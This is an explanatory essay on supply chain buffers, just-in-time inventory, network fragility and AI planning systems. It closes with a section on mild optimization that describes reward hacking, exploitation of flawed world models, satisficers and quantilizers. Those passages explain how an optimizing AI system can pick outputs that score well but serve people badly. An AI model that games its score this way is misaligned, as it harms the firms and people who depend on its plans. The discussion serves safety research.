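Ortiz searched company filings and news reports for phrases such as "just-in-time" and "zero inventory" to identify the year in which each of about 200 listed American manufacturers adopted just-in-time. More than half did so before 1990. He then followed about 5,000 manufacturers from 1980 to 2018 and compared adopters before and after the change, controlling for anything that affected their whole industry in a given year. After adoption, a firm's inventory-to-sales ratio was 13% lower and its sales were 9% higher. Ortiz does not claim that just-in-time caused all of this, since the firms that adopt it may already have been improving.

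Adopters' sales also grew more steadily in ordinary times, but adopters were more exposed to outside shocks. Their sales growth responded 25–30% more strongly to overall economic growth. In a December 2023 revision, Ortiz compared customers of the same supplier in the same year and found that severe weather near the supplier's headquarters reduced adopters' sales by 8.6% more than other firms' sales. A less strict comparison found a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

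Ortiz's model extends this to the whole economy. In the 2022 version, Ortiz compares an economy with just-in-time to one in which no firm can adopt it. With just-in-time, the average firm is worth 1.3% more, and households gain the equivalent of 1.4% more consumption. Ortiz also introduces an unexpected shock, sized to match the 3.4% fall in American output in 2020. Output falls by about 0.4 percentage points more in the just-in-time economy, which makes the contraction around 13% deeper. Some firms run out of materials, and others use what they have more slowly to make it last.

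The damage is much greater in the revised version, which compares an economy like that of 1990–2019 with one like that of 1971–1989 and uses a different shock, a sudden rise in the cost of placing an order. Profits in the leaner economy are 8.8% higher in normal times, but output initially falls by 1.7 points more, and the total loss over the recovery is more than twice as large. If materials also become more expensive to produce, output initially falls by about one point more in the leaner economy.

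Firms in the model do not prepare for the shock because they do not expect it, but a planner who cared only about households would still not want them to be less lean. In the 2022 version, the permanent gain from just-in-time outweighs the extra loss in a crisis unless the shock is roughly ten times as large as the one Ortiz matched to 2020. The gain and loss are closer in the revision, where the permanent gain is only 0.38% of consumption. Ortiz therefore shows that lean firms make an economy more fragile, but not that they hold too little stock. He notes that a model with imperfect competition or a fuller network of suppliers could give a different result.

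### An example with two firms

In this illustrative example, firms A and B compete and depend on the same supplier, which has a 5% chance of failing each year. A buffer would save its owner $30m in a stoppage, or $1.5m a year on average. It costs $2m a year, so by the usual break-even test neither firm should buy one.

But a firm that can deliver when its rival cannot will also win some of the rival's customers. Suppose those customers bring in another $15m of profit. The value of a buffer then depends on what the rival does.

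| | Rival has no stock | Rival has stock |
|---|---|---|
| Saved or gained in a stoppage | $45m | $30m |
| Average value per year | $2.25m | $1.5m |
| Cost per year | $2m | $2m |

One firm, A, buys a buffer, which puts it in the position Toyota held in early 2021. Its competitor, B, then has no stranded customers to win by buying a buffer too, so it does not buy one.

B could still buy a buffer for safety and give up $0.5m a year. But A's buffer would then also be worth only $1.5m, so A could save money by dropping it. If A did, the industry would be back to a single buffer, and B's would pay for itself. B's sacrifice would have changed which firm held the stock without adding any protection.

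Now suppose that each buffer also saves its owner's customers $20m in a stoppage, and that the firm cannot charge them for this. Suppose too that the stranded customers pay A so much that they gain nothing by switching. Two buffers save $100m in a stoppage, or $5m a year on average, and cost $4m, so society is better off with both than with neither.

Society is still better off with only one buffer. B's buffer would save B $30m and its customers $20m, but take $15m of profit from A. The net saving is $35m, or $1.75m a year, which is less than the buffer costs. If the customers' losses were $30m, B's buffer would be worth $2.25m a year to society, but B still would not buy it.

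When B decides whether to buy a buffer, it ignores both what its customers would gain and what A would lose. It has too little reason to buy if the customers' gain is larger, and too much if A's loss is larger. For example, if a buffer cost only $1.4m a year, B would buy one even if its customers gained just $5m in a stoppage, which would make the buffer worth only $1m a year to society.

### When private investment is too low or too high

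In *Supply Chain Resilience: Should Policy Promote International Diversification or Reshoring?* (2023), Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier study the same balance in a more general model. Each firm makes its own version of a consumer product from one essential input, which it can buy from a cheap but risky foreign supplier, from a safer but more expensive domestic one, or from either as needed. Each supplier relationship has a fixed cost, but a firm with both can keep selling when one country's suppliers are cut off.

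The result depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If this elasticity is the same at every price, consumers' gain from another product equals the profit that the product takes from rivals. The remaining problem is that firms charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them. Firms then invest too little in resilience, and a subsidy for having two suppliers makes society better off whatever the costs and risks.

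For many consumer goods, however, demand becomes more elastic as the price rises. When a firm invests in resilience, its rivals then lose more than consumers gain, so firms have too much reason to invest. In one common version of such demand, when a product disappears, consumers lose half as much as the firm loses in profit. If the government had already used consumer subsidies to correct the high prices, the best policy would be a tax on the second supplier equal to its entire fixed cost.

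Governments rarely subsidize consumers in this way. Without such subsidies, private investment in resilience can be too low or too high, because high prices are a reason to encourage it and the profit that resilient firms take from rivals is a reason to discourage it. In the versions of the model that Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier solve, private investment is too low when total demand for the products is highly elastic.

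The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that a company can expect to lose 42% of one year's pretax earnings to disruptions over a decade. Perfect protection would therefore be worth about 4% of an average company's profit each year, before counting any customers it might win from rivals. A firm that paid more than that would probably be making a sacrifice.

The model assumes that firms know the risks and sell directly to consumers, so no other firm has to stop when one of them does. Grossman, Helpman and Sabal (2024), in *Optimal Resilience in Multitier Supply Chains*, extend the analysis to longer chains. Such chains can be very large. General Motors, for example, reports 856 direct suppliers, which have more than 18,000 suppliers of their own. In their model, a firm can protect its own operations, for example with a building that withstands storms, or form ties with more suppliers.

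A firm's buffer also benefits its direct customers, and the firm's bargaining power determines how much of that benefit it gets back. Suppose a buffer costs a supplier $2m a year and saves the supplier and its customers $3m between them. If the supplier can bargain for only 60% of the saving, it receives $1.8m and does not buy the buffer.

The government therefore has a reason to subsidize resilience. If it does not also subsidize purchases between firms, the subsidies should be larger for firms further up the chain, provided that buyers' bargaining power does not increase toward the consumer. If it does subsidize those purchases, firms already have an extra reason to stay open, and the best policy can be to tax resilience rather than subsidize it.

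### Spare capacity and the price of a shortage

A supplier may also build too little capacity because shortages protect its profit margin. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, model suppliers that must install capacity before they know how much their customers will need or what other inputs will cost. They sell part of their output through advance orders at an agreed price and the rest on the spot market at the current price.

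Extra capacity makes it cheaper to meet a surge in orders. But because suppliers compete, part of the saving goes to buyers through a lower spot price. A supplier that builds less has higher costs in a surge, but it can pass them on and add its usual markup. The difference appears in the rules for choosing capacity:

Best for society: α·r·K = (1 − α)·E[w·L]

Best for the supplier: α·r·K = (1 − α)·E[w·L] − E[s·Y]

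- K is the amount of capacity, and r is its cost per unit.
- w·L is spending on inputs that the supplier can adjust at once, such as temporary labor.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of those adjustable inputs in production.
- s is the amount by which another unit of capacity lowers the spot price, and Y is the quantity sold at that price.
- E means the average over everything that might happen.

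The last term is the revenue that suppliers expect to lose when more capacity lowers the price. Because suppliers count this loss, they build less than a planner would, even if there are no rare disasters and every firm predicts the risks correctly. The planner would not build enough for every possible surge either, since most of that capacity would usually stand idle.

The result requires suppliers to have some power over prices and contracts that cannot cover every possible event. Capponi and colleagues leave out inventories, so they show a shortage of spare capacity, not stock. More competition would reduce the problem by lowering the markup, so the model is a poor argument for protecting suppliers from competition to make them safer.

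Some industries might have more capacity than the model predicts. A firm may keep spare capacity to discourage new competitors, and powerful buyers may order ahead or use several suppliers so that no single supplier can exploit a shortage.

### Networks on a precipice

The harm from a stoppage can spread well beyond a firm's direct customers. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, and reduced the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) cites this case and shows how an entire network can become fragile even when each firm has backup suppliers.

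In their model, a product needs several custom-made inputs, each of which needs several of its own, and so on for many stages. A firm can produce if it has at least one working supplier of every input. In a very long chain, the share of firms able to produce has to satisfy:

r = (1 − (1 − x·r)ⁿ)ᵐ

- r is the share of firms able to produce, which is also the chance that a given supplier can.
- x is the chance that the relationship with that supplier works, without a lost shipment or a misunderstood order.
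- n is the number of possible suppliers of each input.
- m is the number of essential inputs.

The chance that one supplier delivers is x·r, so the chance that all n fail is (1 − x·r)ⁿ. The firm needs at least one supplier to deliver each of its m inputs.

Suppose that every firm in a very long supply chain needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers of each. If supply relationships work 90% of the time, about 97% of firms can produce. At 85%, about 86% can. Below about 84.4%, production collapses to zero. The fall is less sudden in a shorter chain but still steep. With ten stages of custom-made inputs, reducing the reliability of relationships from 85% to 80% cuts the share of final producers that can operate from 87% to 42%.

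Firms can raise x by spending money on their relationships. Individual firms may well stop spending near the precipice, where a planner never would because a little more spending brings a huge gain. When suppliers are fairly reliable, each firm can count on having one that works and spend less on its own relationships. Each firm also ignores how its failures affect firms further down the chain. Elliott and colleagues prove that this leaves the network at the precipice for a whole range of costs and profits. Such a network copes well with separate failures, but a small problem that affects every relationship, such as tighter credit, can stop production.

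The result depends on products needing several custom-made inputs through many stages of production, and on firms being unable to repair or replace supply relationships during the crisis. Calvó López and Golub observe in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that an economy has more ways to substitute than a single company does. Golub helped develop the precipice model, so he evidently does not regard it as a forecast of how a whole economy will behave.

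*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* simulates firms that suffer random changes in productivity. Each firm stocks enough of every input to operate for a certain number of periods without deliveries. The economy keeps running if stocks stay above a critical level, which depends on the size of the shocks, though output becomes more volatile as stocks approach that level. Below it, local shortages spread, and a large economy almost certainly collapses eventually.

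The paper argues that competition pushes firms toward this critical level because stock is expensive. The model does not include this pressure, although it is the part of the argument most relevant to slack. Each simulation fixes the level of stock, and firms do not weigh its cost against the losses it prevents. As volatility rose, firms would see more shortages and might start stocking up before the economy reached the danger point. In Ortiz's revised model, some firms abandon just-in-time after a supply shock, which fits that possibility.

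The collapse also depends on strong assumptions. In the model, inputs are perishable and have no substitutes, firms follow simple ordering rules, and prices do not rise to ration scarce goods. If firms can switch quickly among enough alternative suppliers, as Denso did in the Nexperia stoppage, the fragile state can disappear.

### Charging for reliability

Competition can also reward a reliable firm, because customers who would lose money in a stoppage have a reason to pay for protection. In the two-firm example, customers who would lose $30m should be willing to pay up to $1.5m a year for a guaranteed supply. B needs $0.5m of this to make its buffer worthwhile. A would then need the same from its own customers, since it could no longer count on winning B's customers. If both firms can charge the extra $0.5m, both hold stock without giving up any profit, and their buffers are self-insurance.

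This works best when a large customer can check what it is paying for. Toyota, for example, pays toward its suppliers' chip stocks, and a buyer can count chips in a warehouse. The efforts Elliott and colleagues have in mind are much harder to write into a contract. They draw on a study of New York clothing manufacturers, who visited suppliers' workshops, questioned odd instructions in case they were mistakes, and built friendships across companies. A court could hardly judge whether a supplier had done enough of this.

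A contract can instead make the supplier pay if it fails to deliver. If B owed its customers $30m after a stoppage, a buffer would be worth $3m a year to B, which would buy one without anyone inspecting its warehouse. This only works if the penalty applies in the disasters that matter most and B is able to pay it. A small supplier that would go bankrupt after paying $10m has little reason to worry about the other $20m.

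In the model by Capponi and colleagues, advance orders guarantee suppliers a minimum of sales but do not fund the capacity that a surge would require. Buyers order ahead only the amount they are certain to need, and suppliers offer no discount for ordering more because they expect to earn at least as much on the spot market. Capponi and colleagues acknowledge that risk-averse buyers may offer better terms to resilient suppliers, which would lead to more capacity than the model predicts.

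Reputation can partly replace a contract when the same firms trade often, as the New York clothing manufacturers did. A supplier that is late every few months soon becomes known for it. But a decade can easily pass without a serious stoppage, and until then customers see the same deliveries from a supplier with a buffer as from one without. The supplier without a buffer can charge less, and a buyer who has not inspected either warehouse cannot tell whether the lower price comes from efficiency or from having no reserve.

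Small customers face the further difficulty that each has too little at stake to justify checking a factory's stock. If a stoppage would cost each of 100,000 households $300, their total loss is $30m, the same as in the example, but each household should pay only $15 a year for protection. A shop that buys on their behalf could check the stock, but it would have to persuade them to pay more for a product that looks the same as its competitor's until there is a shortage.

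## When planners overrule the software

At many firms, software calculates how much stock to order, and a planner can accept or change the result. Changing it means rejecting the plan that scores best by the firm's own measure, so overrides are a natural place to look for firms that accept a worse score for safety. Planners override the software often, and at one grocer they added stock during the pandemic, but there is little sign that they meant to give up profit. They seem to have thought the software was wrong, and in some cases they were right.

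### A grocer's safety stock in 2020

Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, studied a distribution center that belongs to a European online grocer. The grocer's software recommends an order for each product:

Order = forecast demand over the lead time + safety stock − stock on hand and on order

The safety stock is a multiple of the standard deviation of past forecast errors, so it grows when the forecasts get worse. Purchasing managers could not easily change the forecasts or the stock records, but they could change the order by raising or lowering the safety stock.

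The study uses daily records for 17 kinds of fresh fruit and vegetables from October 2018 to September 2019, and for 28 products, including meat, drinks and toiletries, from 2020. The records show what managers ordered but not what the software had recommended, so the study has no count of overrides. Wang and colleagues instead reconstructed the recommendations from an interviewee's description, assuming that the software used the previous 30 days' errors. Actual orders were close to the reconstructed recommendations before the pandemic and generally higher in 2020.

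Wang and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if managers had followed the software.

| Effect of following the software | 2018–2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in stock | +3 points | +9 points |
| Average stock, in days of sales | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| Waste | No clear change | −67% |

In 2020, following the software would have raised the share of days in stock from about 84% to 93%. The study does not estimate the savings, but fewer shortages, less stock and less waste would all have saved the grocer money. The evidence on stock is weaker than it looks in the table, because a test of all the methods together found no significant difference in 2020.

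Managers ordered more and still ran out more often, possibly because the extra orders came at the wrong times. A manager who orders too much lettuce in a frightening week may throw half away, order less the next week and run short.

The simulation is also biased toward the software. It treats recorded sales as demand, which understates demand on days when the grocer ran out. The simulated software therefore had less demand to meet than the managers did on the days they ran short. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which probably matters most in 2020, when shortages were common. The two periods are also hard to compare because the products changed.

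The simulation suggests that the grocer had both more shortages and higher costs than if the managers had followed the software. If they had been paying for extra safety, shortages should have fallen. The managers apparently believed the risk was greater than the software had calculated, so the extra stock looks like a failed attempt at self-insurance. A grocer that only wanted more protection could have raised the service level in the formula and let the software work out how much more of each product to hold.

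### Algorithm aversion and missing information

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's recommendation in favor of one's own judgment even when the algorithm's is better. In experiments that Wang and colleagues review, people forgave a person's mistakes more readily than a program's and were more likely to reject a good algorithm when outcomes were hard to predict. They were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answer a little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grocer's managers doubted whether the software suited the new conditions, and that neither they nor its developers had time to find out.

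Some overrides are hard to explain by what the planner knows. In a field experiment described in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers repeatedly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none.

Planners often have information that the software lacks. Supply Chain Now points out that replenishment software generally relies on the stock record, even though the record can differ from what is on the shelf. A manager who has seen an empty shelf is right to ignore a recommendation to order nothing.

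*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a test at a car-parts retailer, where software flagged slow-selling products for removal from stores. Buyers wanted to keep more than half of them. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

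But for new products, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The software had no sales history for these parts, but buyers could ask suppliers what car dealers were already ordering.

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the demand forecast, but the software still decided how much to stock. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products. Nearly all of the gain came from the top-earning fifth of products, and the changes reduced profit on some low-earning products.

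Kesavan and colleagues also show when a change makes a forecast more accurate:

Variance of the new error = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2·Cov(ε, η)

- ε is the error in the software's forecast.
- η is the change that the merchant makes.
- Cov(ε, η) is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low.

Every change a planner makes adds some variance, so it helps only if it removes more by cancelling the software's error. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130.

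This may explain why the grocer's managers did worse. Safety stock depends on how predictable sales are. A planner may well know that a product's sales are about to rise, but is less likely to know how much harder they have become to predict. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at judging changes in variability.

### What planning systems decide in 2026

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 a single AI system has managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its Chinese shopping site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Amazon also uses software to decide what to buy and where to put it, according to Inside Retail (2025). Amazon says its newest forecasting model covers hundreds of millions of products a day and accounts for weather and holidays.

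Other systems leave more to people. Tedarik Zinciri News (2026) describes Connect Decisions, a planning product from Amazon's cloud business whose AI agents trace the cause of a problem, propose a remedy and sort thousands of alerts so that planners see the urgent ones first. A company representative said it could also find unnecessary inventory by detecting "invisible patterns", but the article gives no measured result to support this sales claim. In Fortune (2025), an executive says AI systems can now reroute shipments and move stock between locations automatically.

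Planners follow some kinds of AI advice most of the time. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) reports that in most markets PepsiCo carried out about 85% of the promotions its AI system recommended. The figure is PepsiCo's own and does not cover inventory. A bad promotion is also easier to reverse than a shortage of parts.

Large firms expect to automate more. KPMG's *The State of Next-Gen Supply Chain* (2026) surveyed 462 people at companies with at least $1bn in revenue. It found that 43% had AI working in some part of their supply chain and 78% planned at least moderate autonomy by 2027. These answers may be optimistic, since 84% also called their supply chains completely digitalized, up from 20% in 2024. Of the respondents, 37% listed larger inventory buffers among their responses to new risks.

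How much protection an automated system provides depends on its objective. At Alibaba, managers set targets for availability and how quickly stock should sell, and the system turns those targets into weights. In one test, a one-percentage-point cut in the share of days out of stock counted as much as holding goods for two fewer days.

This objective, as Xie and colleagues describe it, does not cover rare disruptions. Alibaba aims to retrain the system about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, and in training every order arrives on schedule. Xie and colleagues warn that a system trained this way may hold too little stock if delivery times vary a lot. Like the usual safety stock formula, such a system helps little with a rare, long stoppage, so a firm that wanted a reserve like Toyota's would have to impose it as a separate rule.

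### Language models in inventory games

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) also tested whether language models can make ordering decisions on their own. They had the models play the beer game, with separate AI agents acting as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. In the best setup, total costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams.

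The results varied widely even when nothing about the game changed. Over 30 runs with the same customer demand, agents using GPT-5 mini averaged a cost of 3,927, but their worst run cost 8,644. With another model, Qwen-3 4B, orders varied little from run to run at the retailer and much more at the factory, a pattern Long and colleagues call the "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not solve the problem, which suggests that the model had no stable ordering policy.

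A spending limit worked better. It stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing a huge order, and it cut average costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% with Qwen-3 4B, the best performer. These savings would give a firm reason to adopt the limit even if it did not care about safety. Training on the costs of the whole supply chain improved reliability most. All of these models are small or have since been overtaken, so newer ones may be steadier and gain less from a spending limit.

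*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a standard ordering formula on 1,320 inventory problems. Each method's score was its profit as a share of what it would have earned by meeting all demand with no stock left over. The formula scored 0.445 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494. The best method, which scored 0.538, gave the model the formula's recommendation and let the model override it. The model was especially useful when orders got lost, which the formula could not detect. The formula did better when demand was steady, because the model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend.

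Human overrides also helped. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who saw both recommendations and made the final decision scored 0.534, while the model scored 0.482 without human input. People who could only give the model general guidance every four periods scored 0.464. Participants helped most when the model's assessment of the situation was wrong, for example when it failed to detect a lost order.

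The model also held too much stock when shortages were cheap. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when a missed sale cost the same as holding a unit for one period, and in 76% when a missed sale cost 19 times as much. The formula's figure rose from 47% to 60%. A firm that let such a model do its ordering would get a buffer nobody had chosen, and the buffer would hardly grow if shortages became far more costly. Studies cited in *OptiRepair* (2026) found that language models also repeat human mistakes, such as chasing recent demand.

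### Lower stock or fewer shortages

A firm with better forecasts can hold less stock, have fewer shortages, or do some of both. In the earlier safety stock example, a firm needed 839 units to get through 95% of order cycles without running out. If better forecasts reduced the uncertainty by 20%, it could still get through 95% of cycles with 671 units, or keep all 839 and get through 98%.

Firms have made both choices. The table compares AI systems with the methods they replaced. The last three rows come from *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), which reports trials at a large online retailer.

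| Test | Change in stock | Change in shortages or sales |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba pilot, 2024 | −9.5 days | Stockout rate down 0.83% |
| Alibaba rollout, April 2025 | −1 to −2 days | No clear change in stockouts |
| Online retailer, trial 1 | −15.2% | No clear change in sales |
| Online retailer, trial 2 | +11.1% | Sales +3.4% |
| Online retailer, trial 3 | +3.3% | Sales +1.8% |

Alibaba's pilot improved both measures, but the company had picked products with serious inventory problems. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) reports that an algorithm also beat human buyers on both measures in an earlier field experiment there. In the full rollout, Alibaba used the whole benefit to reduce stock. Based on a simulation of what the old system would have done, it estimates that it holds 350 million yuan less stock, on a total of about 5 billion, and saves 13.3 million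 yuan a year in capital costs.

In trial 1, the online retailer used a system that Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues developed mainly at Amazon and described in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022). The system in the later trials was also trained to allow for suppliers delivering late, in several shipments or less than the retailer ordered. It held more stock than the retailer's existing method and scored 2.7% to 3.5% higher on the measure it was trained to maximize. It probably held more stock because its assumptions about suppliers were more realistic.

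No firm in these tests kept stock that its system classed as unprofitable. The tests also measured reliability over months of ordinary trade. Alibaba served customers as well as before with less stock in April 2025, but that month's results could not show whether the extra days of stock would have helped in a long stoppage.

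## What the record implies for mild optimization by AI

Alibaba's replenishment system looks for the orders that score best on its managers' targets, and most planning software works much the same way. A mildly optimizing system would instead settle for a plan that is good enough. This is meant to be safer, because no score covers everything that matters to a firm and the people around it. A system that searches hard for the highest score tends to find plans that score well because of what the score leaves out. But a milder plan, like a buffer, usually looks more expensive by the firm's own measure.

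### Why a hard search finds mistakes

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI system that can give three answers to a request. The system's score is 60% true quality and 40% an unrelated feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | How often the system gives it at first | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
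|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer gives answer C every time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4. The score looks useful at first because answer A is better than answer B and scores higher, and answer C rarely comes up.

Researchers call this reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the mechanism as amplification, in which selecting by score makes a rare error common. A score can therefore agree well with past data and still be a bad target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the score must also be reliable in the cases that optimization leads to, which are often unusual and have little data behind them.

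A planning system can also exploit errors in its model of the world, even if someone has formally proved its plans safe, because the proof holds only relative to that model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with such proofs. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system stays within the specification.

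Suppose a firm requires two suppliers for every critical part, and a verifier confirms that the chance of losing both in a year is below 0.3%. In the world model, suppliers fail independently, but some pairs actually buy their plastic from the same plant, which makes them slightly cheaper. Software that compares thousands of pairs on price will tend to choose these. Every plan passes the check and the proof contains no error, but the real chance of losing both suppliers could be close to 5%. If the firm had picked at random from the approved pairs, its chance of choosing a risky one would have equaled the share of risky pairs among them.

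Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure. They require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification without leaving a substantial gap between it and what people meant. A firm that cannot name its suppliers' suppliers is far from meeting the world-model requirement, so it has a reason not to search too hard even within limits it has checked.

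### Satisficers and quantilizers

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon described a simple form of mild optimization, which he called satisficing. A person who satisfices decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that meets that standard. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $300,000 instead of waiting for the best one.

Satisficing works less well as a safety rule for software. If a firm asks for any plan that costs less than $95m, the cheapest and strangest plan also qualifies, and a system that searches by driving down cost may reach that one first. The rule doesn't limit the harm a plan might do.

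A quantilizer does have such a limit. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 conference. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), imagines a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which is a range of options with a probability for each, such as the plans a firm's own planners might make. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. The bound is:

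Expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

If q is 1%, each plan in the best 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, and every other plan becomes impossible. Expected harm can therefore grow by a factor of at most 100, even if all the harmful plans are in the best 1%. Nobody has to know in advance what the harm is, as long as the trusted distribution seldom leads to it.

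In the example with three answers, a quantilizer that picks from the top-scoring half gives answer C 4% of the time and answer A otherwise. Its average quality is 0.88, higher than that of both the original system and the one that always picks the highest score. If it picks from the top-scoring tenth, it gives answer C 20% of the time and its average quality falls to 0.80.

The bound is only as good as the distribution it starts from. If a firm's planners have always ignored their suppliers' suppliers, a quantilizer based on their plans will carry over the resulting risk and may increase it. It also cannot find a good plan that the planners would almost never have considered, which could matter in an unprecedented crisis.

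Repetition also weakens the bound. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision, a system that makes one decision a day has a 31% chance of making at least one harmful choice in a year. The firm could instead apply the bound to a whole year's ordering policy, but it would then need a trusted range of whole-year policies.

AI developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so choosing the best of 100 has the same limit on that increase as choosing at random from the best 1%. Developers often keep n small because generating answers costs money, and any safety benefit is then a by-product.

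### What mildness could cost a firm

Suppose a firm trusts the plans its planners write for the coming year. The plans' costs follow a bell curve with an average of $100m and a standard deviation of $2m. One plan in 100,000 contains a serious hidden harm that is not reflected in its cost, such as the use of a cheap supplier that neglects fire safety. Software generates 10,000 plans from this distribution, and the firm decides how to choose among them.

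| Choice | Expected cost | Extra cost compared with the best plan | Chance of the hidden harm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | $100.0m | $7.7m | 1 in 100,000 |
| At random from the best 10% | $96.5m | $4.2m | 1 in 10,000 |
| At random from the best 1% | $94.7m | $2.4m | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the best 0.1% | $93.3m | $1.0m | 1 in 100 |
| The best plan | $92.3m | – | about 1 in 10 |

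The last column assumes the worst case, in which harmful plans always look cheapest. A set of 10,000 plans has a 9.5% chance of including at least one harmful plan, and a firm that takes the best plan would then choose a harmful one. If harm has nothing to do with cost, the risk is 1 in 100,000 in every row, and the firm that chooses from the best 1% gives up $2.4m without reducing its risk. The truth probably lies between these extremes, because neglecting fire safety saves money and harmful plans should therefore be more common among the cheap ones.

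The firm that picks from the best 1% of plans still gets 69% of the savings available from the software. If it previously relied on its planners alone, its costs fall by $5.3m, and it may not feel that it has given anything up. But a competitor that takes the best plan has costs $2.4m lower still. If both sell their output for $100m, the milder firm earns $5.3m, nearly a third less than the competitor's $7.7m.

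Better software increases both the cost of milder optimization and the risk of taking the best plan. With a million plans to choose from, the best costs about $90.3m, and picking from the best 1% costs $4.4m more. But a million plans almost certainly include a harmful one. In the worst case, the chance of harm rises from about 1 in 10 to near certainty for a firm that takes the best plan, while it is still at most 1 in 1,000 for a firm that picks from the best 1%.

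The $2m standard deviation is an assumption. A firm could estimate the real figure by having its software score a sample of past plans, and it might find that mildness costs much less or much more than this.

### The argument from buffers

The history of supply chain buffers suggests the following argument:

1. Firms mostly keep slack that they expect to repay its cost.
2. Much of the benefit of mild optimization goes to people outside the firm or concerns events that nobody has yet seen.
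3. Few competing firms will therefore adopt mild optimization unless someone gives them a reason to.

The claim about slack fits what firms did after 2020. Neither Toyota nor SIG is known to have kept a buffer while expecting to lose money on it, and American inventories show no sign of a large, lasting buffer of any kind.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because outsiders can rarely tell what a firm expected. A company that paid slightly more for safety than it thought worthwhile would look the same as one that was slightly pessimistic about the risk. The claim is therefore well supported for large, lasting sacrifices but uncertain for small ones. Mildness in the example would be a large sacrifice, costing nearly a third of profit. A firm could reduce that cost by using mild optimization only for its most dangerous decisions, much as Toyota limited its list to 500 priority items.

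Who benefits from the milder rule depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a fire at the negligent supplier would cause $100m of damage, of which the firm would bear $20m through lost production and lawsuits. In the worst case, choosing from the best 1% lowers the chance of this harm by 9.4 percentage points. That saves $9.4m on average and costs the firm $2.4m, but the firm's share of the saving is only $1.9m. The firm would therefore lose about $0.5m by adopting the milder rule, even though society would gain overall. The same problem arises with a buffer whose owner cannot charge customers for the protection they get.

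Even the $1.9m assumes that the firm takes the risk seriously. A harm that occurs in one plan out of 100,000 will almost never appear in the firm's records, since a review of 1,000 past plans would have only a 1% chance of including a harmful one. Carmakers failed to prepare for a shortage of Nexperia's chips partly because such cheap parts seemed easy to get. If the firm puts the chance that its best plan hides the harm at 1% instead of 9.5%, its share of the expected saving drops to about $0.2m.

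### When a firm gains from its own mildness

A firm suffers too when its planning system exploits a bad model, often before anyone else does. If Alibaba's replenishment system cuts stock too far because its training assumed punctual deliveries, Alibaba loses the sales. Self-interest alone could lead a firm to adopt something like the spending limit that cut AI agents' costs in the beer game.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect such cases. As a system optimizes an imperfect score more strongly, true performance may improve up to a "hacking threshold" and then decline. Under the paper's assumptions, true performance changes direction at most once, so the best strength of optimization is either a single intermediate point or an extreme. If it is an intermediate point, a firm that cares only about profit should stop there.

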